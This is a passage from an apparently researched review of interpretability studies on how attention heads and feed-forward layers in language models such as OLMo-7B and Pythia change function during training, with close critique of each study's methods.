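| Measure | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| General activation | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Entity activation | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Answer activation for capitals | 0.30 | 0.30 |
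| Label | General | Relation-answer |

The head's activity on answers is 0.30 at both the early and late checkpoints, but by the late one it had dropped out of some circuits for the connecting words, such as "has the capital city of". The study would label it a general head at the early checkpoint, where it passed both tests, and a relation-answer head at the late one, where it qualified only for that narrower label. The label would change even though the head gained nothing. In the previous section's terms, this is narrowing, but it looks like reassignment.

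In the other direction, if the same head's general activation rose from 0.08 to 0.12, it would be reclassified from relation-answer to general, even if it still handled capitals as before. Some of the 338 moves from relation-answer to general may be of this kind, so the net flow towards general roles is not good evidence that heads lost their specialised functions either.

Subtraction can also hide a real change. If a general head's answer activation for capitals rose from 0.05 to 0.60 while its general activation stayed above 0.1, the head would still be labeled general. The transition counts would therefore omit this case of extension, in which a general component takes on fact recall.

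The thresholds cause a separate problem among the specialised roles, where changes on just two tokens can take a head through three roles. A head counts as relation-answer if it passes the threshold for any one relation, and as answer-specific if it passes for any one fact. There are 19 facts about capitals. If each answer is a single token, a head that is in the circuit for two of them scores 2/19, or 0.105, and counts as relation-answer. If it drops out of one of the two circuits, it becomes answer-specific. If it also drops out of the other, and helps with no other answer, it becomes deactivated.

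About 60% of all switches in the study are between the answer-specific role and these two neighbouring roles. One would expect this pattern if many heads were close to the importance cutoff, so that noise could put them in the circuit for an answer at one checkpoint and just outside it at the next. The switches could also reflect real learning, since a head that learned a single new fact would show the same pattern.

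Hakimi and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed threshold may introduce bias, but report the same overall trends with other values in a reasonable range. This makes the growth in the number of active heads more convincing. It is weaker evidence for individual switches, because some heads will be close to any threshold.

### The gap before the final model

Answer-specific heads show the most turnover. Hakimi and colleagues stress that even the checkpoint just before the final model has an IoU of only 0.2 with the final model's answer-specific heads. The transition counts imply that there were 72 answer-specific heads at 838 billion tokens. Of these, 28 kept the label and 44 lost it, while 51 other heads gained it, which gives a similar IoU of 28/123, or about 0.23. The same calculation gives 0.33 for relation-answer heads and 0.76 for general heads.

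But "just before" refers to the order of the checkpoints in the study, and the last two are very far apart in training. The last intermediate checkpoint is at 0.84 trillion tokens. Hakimi and colleagues used the April 2024 version of OLMo-7B, which was trained on 2.05 trillion tokens according to the Allen Institute for AI's *Model Card for OLMo 7B April 2024* (2024). By that figure, more than half of the training lies between the two checkpoints, and the gap is nearly 60 times the usual distance between neighbouring checkpoints. Hakimi and colleagues give the final checkpoint as 2.73 trillion tokens, which does not match the model card and would make the gap even longer.

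The training also changed during that gap. In the first stage, Ai2 trained the model on about 2 trillion tokens of the Dolma dataset and stopped while the learning rate, which sets how much each batch changes the weights, was still high. In the second stage, Ai2 trained it on another 50 billion tokens while steadily lowering the learning rate to zero. This data left out the main web crawl and included all the available Wikipedia text, along with mathematical web pages and a collection of instructions. Ai2 reports that the second stage added two to three points of performance.

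All the intermediate checkpoints come from early in the first stage. According to the schedule in the model card, the learning rate at 838 billion tokens was still more than 80% of its peak. The IoU of 0.2 therefore reflects at least three changes: more than a trillion further tokens, a shift in the data toward encyclopedic text, and the end of the large weight updates that keep a model fluctuating during training. Separating their effects would require checkpoints from the intervening period. Judging how low 0.2 is would also require comparing it with the overlap expected by chance.

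195 heads had a different label in the final model than at 838 billion tokens. In the second half of the intermediate checkpoints, about 100 heads switched labels between one checkpoint and the next. The gap to the final model was nearly 60 times as long, but surprisingly, it produced only about twice as many changes. Components may have changed more slowly later in training. Many heads also probably moved back and forth between the same few labels, and comparing two distant checkpoints would miss most of those moves.

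### Feed-forward layers switched less

All 32 feed-forward layers contributed to producing answers. Early in training, most counted as general and a few as relation-answer or answer-specific. Around checkpoints 7 and 8 (146 to 167 billion tokens), when accuracy passed 80%, many general layers became relation-answer layers. Over the whole period, however, Hakimi and colleagues found very few switches, nearly all between these two roles. Feed-forward layers from the middle of the network upwards hardly changed role.

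According to the paper's main text, specialised feed-forward layers mostly revert to general ones, while an appendix describes both general and relation-answer layers as likely to keep their role. These accounts don't fully match, but both could be true if layers that became relation-answer tended to stay that way for a while, and the few that became answer-specific soon reverted to general.

Of all the results, the shift at checkpoints 7 and 8 looks most like general components taking on fact recall, because it happened around when the model learned to give the right answers. But it has the same weakness as the switches among heads. With a threshold of 0.9, a feed-forward layer whose general activation fell from 0.92 to 0.88 would lose its general label. If it remained in the circuit for over 90% of the answers in some relation, it would be relabelled a relation-answer layer, although it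 was no more involved in producing answers than before.

Hakimi and colleagues give two reasons for caution about the apparent stability of these layers. One is that the high threshold may exaggerate how general they look. This is hard to reconcile with the definitions, since a higher threshold makes it harder for a layer to qualify as general, and a threshold of 0.1 would presumably have made all 32 layers general at every checkpoint. But the high threshold does mean that heads and feed-forward layers were classified by very different criteria, which partly explains why the heads look changeable and the feed-forward layers look stable.

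The more serious reason is the size of these layers, which can hide changes among their neurons. Hakimi and colleagues did not have the computing resources to examine neurons individually. In the abstract that accompanies the conference record, they write that these layers "remain stable, continually refining stored knowledge". The labels support the claim of stability for each layer as a whole. They can't show that any knowledge was refined, because they record only how often a layer is in a circuit and not what it adds to the stream.

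### One model and one method

Hakimi and colleagues also list limits on how far the results generalize. They studied only one model, and they used checkpoints 5,000 steps apart, so they could have missed switches in between. They say that information flow routes can't be applied to the Pythia models, an obvious second case, because these models compute attention and feed-forward outputs in parallel rather than one after the other. The facts are all in English and cover only places and names in their broad sense, and none of the questions are ambiguous.

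They also didn't compare their circuits with those from another method. Activation patching and causal tracing would have taken too much compute across 40 checkpoints of a model this size, and they acknowledge that information flow routes may miss finer interactions between components. Ferrando and Voita checked their method against earlier patching results and found that it recovers most of the known heads for two tasks in the smallest GPT-2. Neither task involves recalling facts, though, and both tests used a fully trained model. Nobody has shown that the heads labelled as fact-recall heads in OLMo-7B at, say, 100 billion tokens are the ones its answers depended on at that point.

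## What do experiments with newly taught facts show?

Hakimi and colleagues could not control when each fact appeared in OLMo-7B's training data. Other researchers control this by inventing facts, which no model can have learned beforehand, and choosing when to teach them. They can then compare the same components before and after the model learns a fact. Earlier work described only the whole model's behaviour. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, found that a model assigns a fact a higher probability each time the fact appears in the training text, and that later forgetting reduces the gain.

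### Attention develops before the model stores facts

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained small transformers from scratch on invented biographies. The standard model has 8 layers of 8 heads and learns about 64,000 people, each with six attributes such as birthplace and employer. Sentences like "James Frida Zhu is a native of Shanghai" always give the name and the type of attribute before the answer, so predicting "Shanghai" requires recall. For each person, the researchers kept 5 of the 25 wordings per attribute for testing, so the model could not succeed by memorising whole sentences.

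The models learned in three phases. First, they quickly learned how common each answer is. After "is a native of", for example, a model would spread its probability over cities regardless of the person. Performance then plateaued for a long time, and the plateau lasted longer when there were more people to learn about. The models started to connect people with their attributes only after the plateau.

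Zucchet and colleagues suspected that attention was developing during the plateau. When a model gets a person's birthplace wrong, training can efficiently correct what the model stores about them only if the position that predicts the answer attends to the name. Otherwise the correction spreads over irrelevant words.

One experiment tested this by saving copies of a model at several points in training, then restarting training from the original random weights. Throughout the new run, every head used the attention weights that a saved copy computed on the same text, while the rest of the model learned as usual. The new run had no plateau when the saved copy came from after the original plateau, but the model learned more slowly when the copy came from earlier in the plateau.

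This is good causal evidence that developed attention makes facts easier to learn. But Zucchet and colleagues believe that the feed-forward layers store the facts, so the evidence shows one kind of component helping another rather than a component being reused.

In the same experiment, however, attention from 500 or 1,000 steps into training was worse for learning facts than attention from the untrained model. Early in training, the heads attended mostly to words such as "is a native of", which indicate the type of answer, and little to the name. Attention to the name grew during the plateau. If the same heads were reused, shifting their attention from the wording to the name, their earlier function may have hindered learning rather than helped it.

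However, Zucchet and colleagues averaged these measurements over all the heads in a layer. Some heads may have kept attending to the wording while others began attending to names. The experiment also held the early attention fixed for the whole run. If heads that start out attending to the wording were free to change, they might learn to attend to names at least as fast as untrained heads.

A better candidate for reuse is an operation in the first layer that gathers the parts of a name at its last token. Recall depends on it because many people share a first or last name. It appeared within a few hundred steps, long before the model could recall anything. Zucchet and colleagues suggest that it helped at that stage to predict which wording comes next. This is plausible because each person's training biographies use only 20 of the 25 wordings, so the full name gives some information about which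 wordings to expect. If they are right, the heads performed the same operation throughout, which first helped to predict wording and later helped to recall facts. This would be extension, in the terms used earlier, and it could happen without any change in the heads' own weights if later layers learned to use their output. The evidence is again average attention, and nobody has ablated these heads at both stages.

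### New facts mostly change the feed-forward layers

Zucchet and colleagues also trained a finished model on facts about new people. Its recall of facts about the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, well before it had learned much about the new ones. Average attention barely changed during this collapse, which suggests that the damage was in the feed-forward layers. In support of this, they reproduced the collapse in a small feed-forward network without attention.

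Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, tested the idea directly by swapping weights. They used random 100-bit sequences, which contain no patterns to learn, so a model can only memorise them. They trained one-layer transformers on 100,000 sequences for 40,000 steps, then on a completely new set for another 40,000. The models then predicted the new sequences well but had forgotten the old ones. The researchers built a hybrid from the final attention weights and the feed-forward weights saved just before the change of dataset. Without further training, the hybrid predicted the old sequences more accurately than the 50% expected by chance.

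The swap shows that the old feed-forward weights contain information about the old sequences that the final model has lost. It also shows that after 40,000 steps of training on unrelated data, attention can still supply input that the old feed-forward weights can use. Retention therefore seems the best description of what the attention layer as a whole did.

But above-chance accuracy is a much weaker standard than the 90% that Nguyen and colleagues require to count a sequence as memorised, so some of what the model knew may have been in the old attention weights. Testing the opposite hybrid, with old attention and new feed-forward weights, would help show how much, but they don't describe that test. The swap also replaces all the heads at once. Because a layer adds up the outputs of its heads, two heads in the same layer could have traded functions completely without changing the hybrid's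 performance.

The models also memorised the second set much faster than the first. After the change, the largest one-layer model, with 57 million parameters, memorised some sequences in just one presentation. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this speed partly to attention, which learns a general way of representing any sequence. A simple classifier using the attention layer's output could tell 1,000 unfamiliar sequences apart with over 80% accuracy, but its accuracy stayed well below 50% when it used the feed-forward output.

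To test whether such attention helps a model learn, they copied the model every 50 steps, froze the attention in the copy, and trained only its feed-forward weights on new sequences. Copies learned better when their attention output separated sequences more clearly. However, later copies also started with feed-forward weights that had trained for longer, which could account for some of the improvement. Zucchet and colleagues avoided this problem by restarting every model from the same random weights.

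In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) found a similar division of labour in pretrained language models. They fine-tuned Llama 3, Pythia, GPT-2 XL and Gemma on facts about invented films, such as which actors starred together. Then they ran the original model but switched to the fine-tuned weights at chosen token positions. Using them only at the first actor's name and at the last token before the answer nearly restored the fine-tuned model's performance. Using them at every other position instead left accuracy close to zero. In some cases, using them at the last token alone was enough, so the model could look up a new fact there even though the original weights had processed the name.

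Nief and colleagues also separated the contributions of attention and the feed-forward layers at the last token. They used a second model, fine-tuned on sentences of the same form but not on the tested facts. Recall worked with this model's attention weights, as long as the feed-forward layers near the end of the network came from the model trained on the facts. Attention apparently had to learn the type of task but not the individual facts.

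The answer-specific heads in OLMo-7B kept that label for only about two checkpoints on average. The experiments with newly taught facts make it less likely that these heads were each learning and then losing particular facts. If feed-forward layers store most of the facts, a head can keep performing the same operation while the facts it helps to recall change.

### Mover heads became more common and relation heads less common

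*How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?* looks more closely at types of attention head. It uses continual pre-training, in which a finished model trains on new text with the same next-token objective. The models were GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Medium, TinyLlama and Phi-1.5, which range from 124 million to 1.3 billion parameters. The new text covers 50,000 people, each of whom appears 1 to 27 times. Four in five are invented, and the rest are real celebrities with invented attributes. The models learned the facts about celebrities more easily, which suggests that they built on what they had already learned about those names.

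At each checkpoint, the researchers looked for the circuit that completes prompts such as "Liora Shane Driscoll lives in the city of". They scored the connection from component u to component v by estimating the effect of replacing u's output with its output on a prompt about someone else:

S(u→v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/m) Σₖ ∂L/∂zᵥ

Here zᵤ and z′ᵤ are the outputs of u on the two prompts, and ∂L/∂zᵥ is how strongly the loss responds to a change at v. This gradient is averaged over m = 5 mixtures of the two prompts. The circuit consists of the highest-scoring connections, with enough kept to reach over 70% of the full model's performance. In GPT-2 Small, this meant keeping 8,000 of 32,491 connections.

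To classify the heads in each circuit, they divided each head's direct contribution to the score of the right answer according to where the head got its information. Let D_s be the part from the subject ("Liora Shane Driscoll") and D_r the part from the relation ("lives in the city of"), each summed over all the people in the sample:

- Mover head: |D_s / D_r| > 10
- Relation head: |D_s / D_r| < 1/10
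- Mixture head: anything in between

In both GPT-2 models, the share of mover heads rose from almost zero while the share of relation heads fell, mainly in the middle and later layers. The share of mixture heads stayed level. The changes largely stopped after 7 of 25 epochs (passes through the training text) in GPT-2 Small and 4 of 15 in GPT-2 Medium. The researchers call this point a phase shift and identified it from how concentrated the importance scores were. Importance quickly became concentrated in fewer connections before the phase shift, and more slowly afterwards.

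The shares alone don't show whether relation heads turned into mover heads. Relation heads may instead have dropped out of the circuit while heads from outside it joined as mover heads. A head would go straight from relation head to mover head only if its ratio rose at least a hundredfold between two checkpoints, so a head that changed more gradually would spend some time as a mixture head.

The first mover heads may have already performed the same function on other prompts. Lv and colleagues had previously found heads in GPT-2 Small that carry a country's name to the end of the prompt. The near-zero share of mover heads at the start means only that few heads in the circuit met the definition on prompts about these people.

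A head can also change class because of what happens elsewhere in the model. A mover head can raise the score of the right city only if the vector at the name carries information the head can use. If earlier layers start adding the city to that vector, D_s can grow even though the head's weights stay the same. This probably doesn't explain the whole trend. When the same set of connections was run at every checkpoint of GPT-2 Small, recall didn't improve until after the phase shift, and the mover heads had already appeared by then.

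In the same test, connections chosen after the phase shift eventually gave 54% better recall, on average, than connections chosen before it, which shows that the change in the circuit matters. The researchers conclude that middle and later layers first learn to extract attributes, and earlier layers then add more information about each person. This fits the order Zucchet and colleagues found, in which attention develops before the model learns the facts.

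Teaching GPT-2 Small a further set of facts changed more than 60% of the connections in its circuit. This could be consistent with the stable attention that Zucchet and colleagues observed, because a connection's score depends on the vectors passing through it as well as on attention. New contents in the feed-forward layers could change many scores while the heads kept attending to the same tokens.

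### One relation head learned to get its information from examples

Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers*, followed individual heads through a change of task. They first taught transformers invented facts in sequences that indicate which attribute to recall. They then gave the models lists of examples, such as "France, Paris; Japan, Tokyo; Canada", where a model must infer from the examples that the next word should be a capital. A two-layer model that had learned the facts almost always failed at this. After fine-tuning on such lists with half of the subjects, it also succeeded on the other half.

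To find out how this works, the researchers used a simpler model with one attention layer, three heads and no feed-forward layer. During pre-training, one head learned to attend to the relation word and raise the score of every answer of that type. Another learned to attend to the subject and lower the score of every answer that doesn't belong to it. Only the right answer ends up with a positive total. With two countries and two relations, the prompt for Canada's capital would work like this:

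| Possible answer | Relation head | Subject head | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ottawa | +1 | 0 | 1 |
| Paris | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Canadian dollar | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Euro | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The lists contain no relation word. After fine-tuning, the same relation head attended to the answers in the examples ("Paris", "Tokyo") and again raised the score of every capital. The subject head attended to the last subject in the list and still lowered the scores of other subjects' answers.

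The relation head contributes the same thing to the answer as before, but it now gets the type of answer from different words. Whether this is extension or reassignment depends on whether the head can still use relation words. In the mathematical version of the model, the head keeps its weights for relation words, which would make the change extension. For the trained model, Vasudeva and colleagues compared the heads' attention and outputs on the lists with what their theory predicts. Ablating the relation head on both kinds of prompt after fine-tuning would settle the question.

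It is less clear whether the relation head's earlier function helped it learn the new one. Vasudeva and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a two-head model that starts from the pre-training solution needs only one or two updates to each matrix that changes. The subject head clearly benefits from pre-training, since the facts in its output weights don't have to change. But the relation head has to learn a new task, linking each answer to others of the same type. Its old output weights respond to relation words, which are missing from the lists, so the proof gives no obvious reason why it should learn this faster than an unused head. In the experiment, a third head had handled the filler words between subject and answer, which are also missing from the lists. That head was presumably free to take on the new task, but the relation head did so instead. This is weak evidence that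 the earlier function made a difference, because it comes from a choice between only two heads.

Another comparison has a similar weakness. When Vasudeva and colleagues pre-trained the one-layer model on 2,048 subjects instead of 256, it recalled the facts perfectly, but its heads matched the predicted subject and relation heads less closely. After fine-tuning on 32 subjects, it also did worse on the others. Less clearly developed heads may have been harder to adapt. But 32 is also a much smaller share of 2,048 than of 256, which alone could have made the task harder.

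The one-layer result shows that a head can keep its output and change where it gets its information, but not how often this happens in language models. Vasudeva and colleagues note that even this small model can reach another solution from a different random start, in which the subject head raises the right answers instead of lowering the wrong ones. The model also has no feed-forward layers, so its heads have to store the facts, which larger models seem to store mostly in their feed-forward layers. And with only three heads, it has few alternatives to adapting one that it already uses, whereas OLMo-7B had hundreds of deactivated heads available.

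## Do heads that copy repeated text take on other functions?

Yin and Steinhardt give the clearest report of heads changing function in ordinary language models. They report that many of the heads that end training as function vector (FV) heads, which encode the task that a prompt demonstrates, were earlier induction heads, which copy repeated text.

If this is right, the heads changed from copying text to encoding tasks, not from a general function to recalling facts. FV heads seem about as general as induction heads, since they help with dozens of tasks, including translating, finding antonyms and capitalising a word. Some of the tasks do require facts, such as naming a country's capital. But the measure that identifies FV heads averages a head's output over many countries, and that average can represent the relation "capital of" but not the fact that Canada's capital is Ottawa.

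### The induction score and the FV score

To find induction heads, Yin and Steinhardt give the model 50 random tokens followed by the same 50 again. At each token of the second copy, an induction head should look back to the first copy and attend to the token that came next. The induction score of head a adds up the attention it gives to these targets:

S_I(a) = Σᵢ α(r′ᵢ → rᵢ₊₁)

Here r′ᵢ is the i-th token of the second copy, rᵢ₊₁ is the token that followed it in the first copy, and α is the attention weight from r′ᵢ to rᵢ₊₁. The score is this quantity averaged over 1,000 random sequences and divided by the head's total attention, so it lies between 0 and 1.

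The FV score comes from an intervention on few-shot prompts, which show examples of a task before asking a question, such as "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Canada:". It takes three steps:

1. Run the model on many correct prompts for task t, each with ten examples, and average the head's output. Call the average āₜ.
2. Shuffle the answers among the examples, so that "France" might now go with "Tokyo".
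3. On the shuffled prompt, replace the head's output with āₜ and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.

S_FV(a) = f(p̃ | a := āₜ)[y] − f(p̃)[y]

Here p̃ is the shuffled prompt and f(p̃)[y] is the probability the model gives the right answer y. If replacing a head's output raised the probability of "Ottawa" from 0.20 to 0.26, the head would score 0.06 on that prompt. The final score is an average over 37 tasks with 100 prompts each.

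Yin and Steinhardt treated the top 2% of heads on each score as the model's induction heads and FV heads. In the Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, that is about 20 of 1,024 heads for each kind. They compared the two sets in 12 finished models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families. The sets shared no heads in seven models and overlapped by 5–15% in the other five. But in most models, FV heads had higher induction scores than about 90–95% of all heads, and induction heads ranked about as high on the FV score. Depth might explain some of this correlation, because both kinds tend to occur in neighbouring layers, with FV heads slightly deeper, and heads elsewhere may score low on both.

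### Few-shot learning depends mostly on FV heads

Earlier work had credited induction heads with few-shot learning. Yin and Steinhardt tested this by replacing the outputs of between 1% and 20% of a model's heads with their averages and measuring accuracy on 19 tasks not used to select the FV heads. Removing FV heads lowered accuracy more than removing induction heads did, especially in larger models. Removing induction heads still lowered accuracy more than removing random heads did.

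Because the two scores are correlated, the second result could come from heads that perform both functions. They therefore repeated the ablations with "exclusion". When removing induction heads, they skipped any head in the top 2% by FV score, and when removing FV heads, they skipped any in the top 2% by induction score. With exclusion, removing induction heads from models with more than a billion parameters lowered accuracy no more than removing random heads did. Removing FV heads still lowered accuracy substantially. The two kinds mattered about equally only in the smallest model, which has 70 million parameters.

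Induction heads are still useful at the end of training. A model usually predicts the 500th token of a text better than the 50th, because it has more context. In models above about 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced this advantage more than removing FV heads did, although the difference was smaller in larger models. Earlier studies often used this advantage to measure in-context learning, which helps explain why they considered induction heads so important.

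### Induction heads appear first

Yin and Steinhardt computed both scores at 8 checkpoints in each of 7 Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, after about 2 billion tokens, and their scores rose sharply before levelling off or falling slightly. FV heads appeared at around step 16,000, after about 34 billion tokens, and their scores kept rising gradually until the end of training. Few-shot accuracy started to improve at about the same time as induction heads appeared.

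Many of the heads that ended training as function vector (FV) heads had high induction scores early on, comparable to those of heads that remained induction heads. As training continued, their induction scores fell and their FV scores rose. Other FV heads had low induction scores throughout.

The paper doesn't count the heads that followed each path, describing them as "some" in places and "many" in others. The total can't be very large, since the top 2% comes to about 63 heads across all seven models, with about 40 in the two largest. The smallest model has only one head in the top 2%, and FV scores in that model are very low. The seven models trained on the same data, so they are not independent tests.

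### Did the heads stop copying?

Yin and Steinhardt offer two interpretations. The heads may abandon copying once they have learned a better way to use examples (reassignment), or they may combine copying with another mechanism (extension).

In favour of the first reading, the paper notes that FV heads appear later in training and deeper in the network than induction heads, as one would expect if a more complex operation were built on a simpler one. Few-shot accuracy starts rising when induction heads appear and continues to rise as FV heads develop. The finished models also depend little on pure induction heads for few-shot tasks, which suggests that a better mechanism has replaced them.

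This last point would be stronger if Yin and Steinhardt had also ablated the induction heads at, say, step 5,000. Without that test, we don't know that few-shot accuracy ever depended on those heads. The difference in depth is hard to interpret because a head can't move between layers. Either the heads that changed were already among the deeper induction heads, or the FV heads that never copied are the deeper ones. Some FV heads always had low induction scores, so a head evidently doesn't need to copy before it can encode tasks. Yin and Steinhardt acknowledge that the first reading, in which induction heads become FV heads, doesn't explain these heads.

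The second reading explains why the two scores are correlated in finished models. Yin and Steinhardt object that if FV heads worked by combining the two mechanisms, those with low induction scores should matter less, yet removing them seriously damaged performance. This objection is weak because they excluded only heads in the top 2% by induction score. An FV head at the 93rd percentile still counts as a low-induction head, although it may do some copying. A head could also have two separate functions, and then its usefulness for few-shot tasks wouldn't depend on its copying.

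We can't tell from the induction and FV scores alone whether a head has changed function, because they measure different things in different units. If a head's induction score falls from 0.6 to 0.3 while its FV score rises from 0 to 0.05, we can't conclude that half of its work has moved from copying to encoding tasks.

A falling induction score might not even mean that the head attends differently in few-shot prompts. At the last colon of "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Canada:", an induction head would attend to the tokens after the earlier colons, which include the example answers. These positions contain useful information about what the task is. A head could keep this attention pattern in prompts with examples but lose it on random tokens, which would lower its induction score.

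This also suggests how copying could help a head become an FV head. A head that already attended to the example answers would only have to learn to extract how each answer relates to its question. That would be reuse, but this explanation is only a guess, because Yin and Steinhardt don't report where the heads attend in few-shot prompts.

The FV score, like other effect sizes, depends on the rest of the model. After 2 billion tokens, a model may have learned few capital cities, and its later layers may not yet use the head's output, so a head could encode the task correctly and still score close to zero. The later rise in FV scores may therefore partly reflect other components learning to use what the head already provided. Comparing tasks would help test this, because some, such as choosing the first item in a list, need no stored facts. If a head already encoded tasks at step 1,000, its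 score should rise above zero on those tasks first.

### Choosing heads by their final scores hides some histories

Yin and Steinhardt selected the heads by their scores at the end of training and traced them backwards. This shows what the final FV heads used to do, but not what usually happens to an induction head. Consider an invented model with 400 heads, 20 of which copy at step 1,000:

| Early in training | At the end | Number of heads | Final set |
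|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | Copies | 6 | Induction |
| Copies | Encodes tasks | 4 | FV |
| Copies | Neither | 10 | None |
| Doesn't copy | Copies | 2 | Induction |
| Doesn't copy | Encodes tasks | 4 | FV |

Only 4 of the 20 early copying heads became FV heads, while 10 stopped copying without becoming FV heads. Tracing heads backwards from the end of training misses those 10, because they are among neither the final copying heads nor the final FV heads. It could also suggest that copying usually leads to task encoding, since half of the final FV heads used to copy.

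Real induction heads do lose the induction pattern in this way. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) describes substantial turnover among the induction heads of three models with about a billion parameters, including dominant heads that lost the pattern. One of these models, Pythia 1B, is also among the seven above. Falling induction scores may therefore be common among induction heads, whether or not the heads later encode tasks.

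However, in the table's invented model, 20% of the early copying heads became FV heads, compared with about 1% of the other 380 heads. A similar difference in real models would be good evidence that copying heads are more likely to become FV heads, although the reason might be their depth in the model rather than the copying itself. Measuring this difference requires selecting heads early in training and following them forwards.

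Selecting heads by their final scores matters even more for the claim that heads change in only one direction. Yin and Steinhardt report finding no induction heads that developed significant FV capabilities. But a head that developed a high enough FV score would be in the final FV set, and they would describe it as an FV head that used to copy. Since the two final sets hardly overlap, this form of the claim is almost true by definition.

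They also say that no induction head had a high FV score earlier in training. This is informative because a head that switched from encoding tasks to copying would be in the final induction set and would have had a high FV score earlier. But FV heads only appeared at around step 16,000, long after the first induction heads. A head could make this switch only if it gained the FV function after that, lost it again and was copying by the end. Eight checkpoints could easily miss the period when it had the FV function, and a head that made the switch but later stopped copying would not be in either set. The observed direction of change may therefore reflect which function is easier to learn more than what individual heads can become.

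Nor did anyone remove the heads' early copying during training, so the histories can't show that it helped them to acquire the FV function.

### Later studies confirm the order but not the change

Two later studies cover parts of the same ground. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, looked only at when induction heads form. They trained small models with different batch sizes (the number of sequences per training step) and context sizes (the number of tokens per sequence), added existing Pythia models of up to 7 billion parameters, and fitted a formula for the step at which induction scores start to rise:

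U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

Here B is the batch size and C is the context size. Model size made no significant difference. Pythia's batches contain 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, so the formula predicts that the rise starts at about step 390. That is compatible with induction heads being in place by around step 1,000, and it explains why Pythia models of very different sizes form them at about the same time. Aoyama and colleagues did not report FV scores, so their results don't show what induction heads do next. They found that induction heads failed to form with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer, or when the training text contained too few repeated pairs of tokens. Researchers could use either condition to delay or prevent copying and see what happens to FV heads.

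*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) measured both scores in models with 360 million to 3 billion parameters, trained on different data than the Pythia models. FV heads again emerged later than induction heads. Ablations with exclusion gave the same pattern at 3 billion parameters. Removing FV heads harmed few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did, while the model's use of long contexts depended more on induction heads.

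But they did not test whether the same heads changed from one function to the other. They selected one set of heads by final induction score and another by final FV score, then traced each set back through training. They did not show whether the sets overlap or plot the early induction scores of the final FV heads. They also trained only one model of each kind at each size.

One of their models still offers some indirect evidence. It starts with four layers and grows to 36 by repeatedly duplicating a block of layers, after which the copies train independently. Each final head therefore descends from a head in the original four layers. Ten of the twelve final induction heads descend from L2H9 and L2H10, which already copied strongly before the first duplication. Six of the twelve final FV heads descend from L3H13 and L3H15, so at least half of the FV heads don't descend from L2H9 or L2H10.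 However, L3H13 and L3H15 may also have copied early on, so their descendants could still have changed function.

This model also finished with higher induction scores but lower FV scores than an ordinary model of the same size. If induction heads were good starting points for FV heads, we might expect a model with stronger induction heads to develop stronger FV heads too. The result is only weak evidence against that idea, because each model was trained only once and the training method changes many other things.

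### From copying tokens to copying words

*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) reports what may be a related change. It distinguishes induction heads that copy one token at a time from "concept" induction heads, which copy a whole word or name even if it consists of several tokens, such as "waxwing", which might be split into "w", "ax" and "wing".

The test for concept heads uses a prompt in which a sequence of random tokens ends with a word made of several tokens and then repeats. It saves a head's output just before the word would reappear and inserts that output into a run on a prompt with a different first half. If this raises the probability of the word's second token, the head has probably carried information about the whole word. The test for token-copying heads uses only random tokens and measures the probability of the next token.

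The concept and token-copying scores both measure how much patching changes a probability, so they are easier to compare than the induction and FV scores. In OLMo-2-7B, some of the heads with the highest final concept scores had high token-copying scores earlier in training. The pattern was less clear in Pythia-6.9B. Feucht and colleagues suggest that concept heads might develop from token-copying heads, but these heads were also chosen by their final scores.

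Their results on finished models make it more plausible that one head can have several functions. In Llama-2-7B, the head with the third-highest token-copying score also attends to the ends of words, as concept heads do. In both Llama models they studied, the top concept head is also the top FV head by a large margin. The two functions are still different, because patching the top concept heads from one translation prompt into another made the model translate a different word into the same language, while patching the top FV heads made it translate the same word into a different language. If a single head can contribute to both, a head that becomes an FV head does not necessarily stop copying.

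### Copying as the later function

A head can also have another function before it starts copying repeated text. In Wang and colleagues' (2024) two-layer model, the heads that became induction heads first helped predict short, common sequences of tokens. So did heads 0:1 and 0:4, which became previous-token heads, meaning that they attend to the token just before the current one and supply information that induction heads need. Head 0:7, as described earlier, first helped predict sequences such as "Fitzgerald" and later matched brackets.

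Wang and colleagues found these changes with a measure called the refined local learning coefficient, which estimates how precisely a head's weights have to be set. They shift the weights of one head slightly, hold the rest of the model fixed, and see how much the loss (the model's prediction error) rises on average:

λ̂ = nβ(E[ℓ(w)] − ℓ(w*))

Here w* is the trained weights, ℓ is the loss, E is an average over nearby weights w that favours those with a low loss, and n and β are constants. A head that has memorised many sequences gets a high value because most small changes to its weights damage something it has memorised, while a head that follows a simple rule, such as copying, gets a low one. The heads' values were similar at first and then diverged. Grouping the heads by how their values changed during training reproduced the classification by function.

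Wang and colleagues also computed the measure using the predictions of a one-layer model, which can handle only simple sequences, in place of ordinary text. Between about steps 6,500 and 8,500 of 50,000, the values on this data started to fall relative to those on ordinary text, which suggested that the heads were losing information about simple sequences.

They then intervened at successive checkpoints, replacing the outputs of head 0:7 and the other sequence-predicting heads in layer 0 with averages, but only in the input to head 1:5, which matches brackets. With nested brackets, this started to raise the loss at about the time they expected the layer-0 heads to take on a supporting function. Unlike the induction and FV scores, this is causal evidence that the group gained a new function, but it doesn't isolate the contribution of head 0:7.

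The previous-token heads are the strongest hint of reuse in this model. To complete "Fitzgerald", a head has to attend to the tokens just before the missing piece. A head that first did this for a few familiar sequences could have later done it for every token. If so, its function became more general, the opposite of the order that Hakimi and colleagues propose for OLMo-7B.

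## How does a task survive when its heads change?

A model can keep performing a task while some of the heads behind it lose their functions and others take over. Tigges and colleagues reported this in 2024, before the work on OLMo-7B and on function vector heads. They followed Pythia models through training on four simple tasks:

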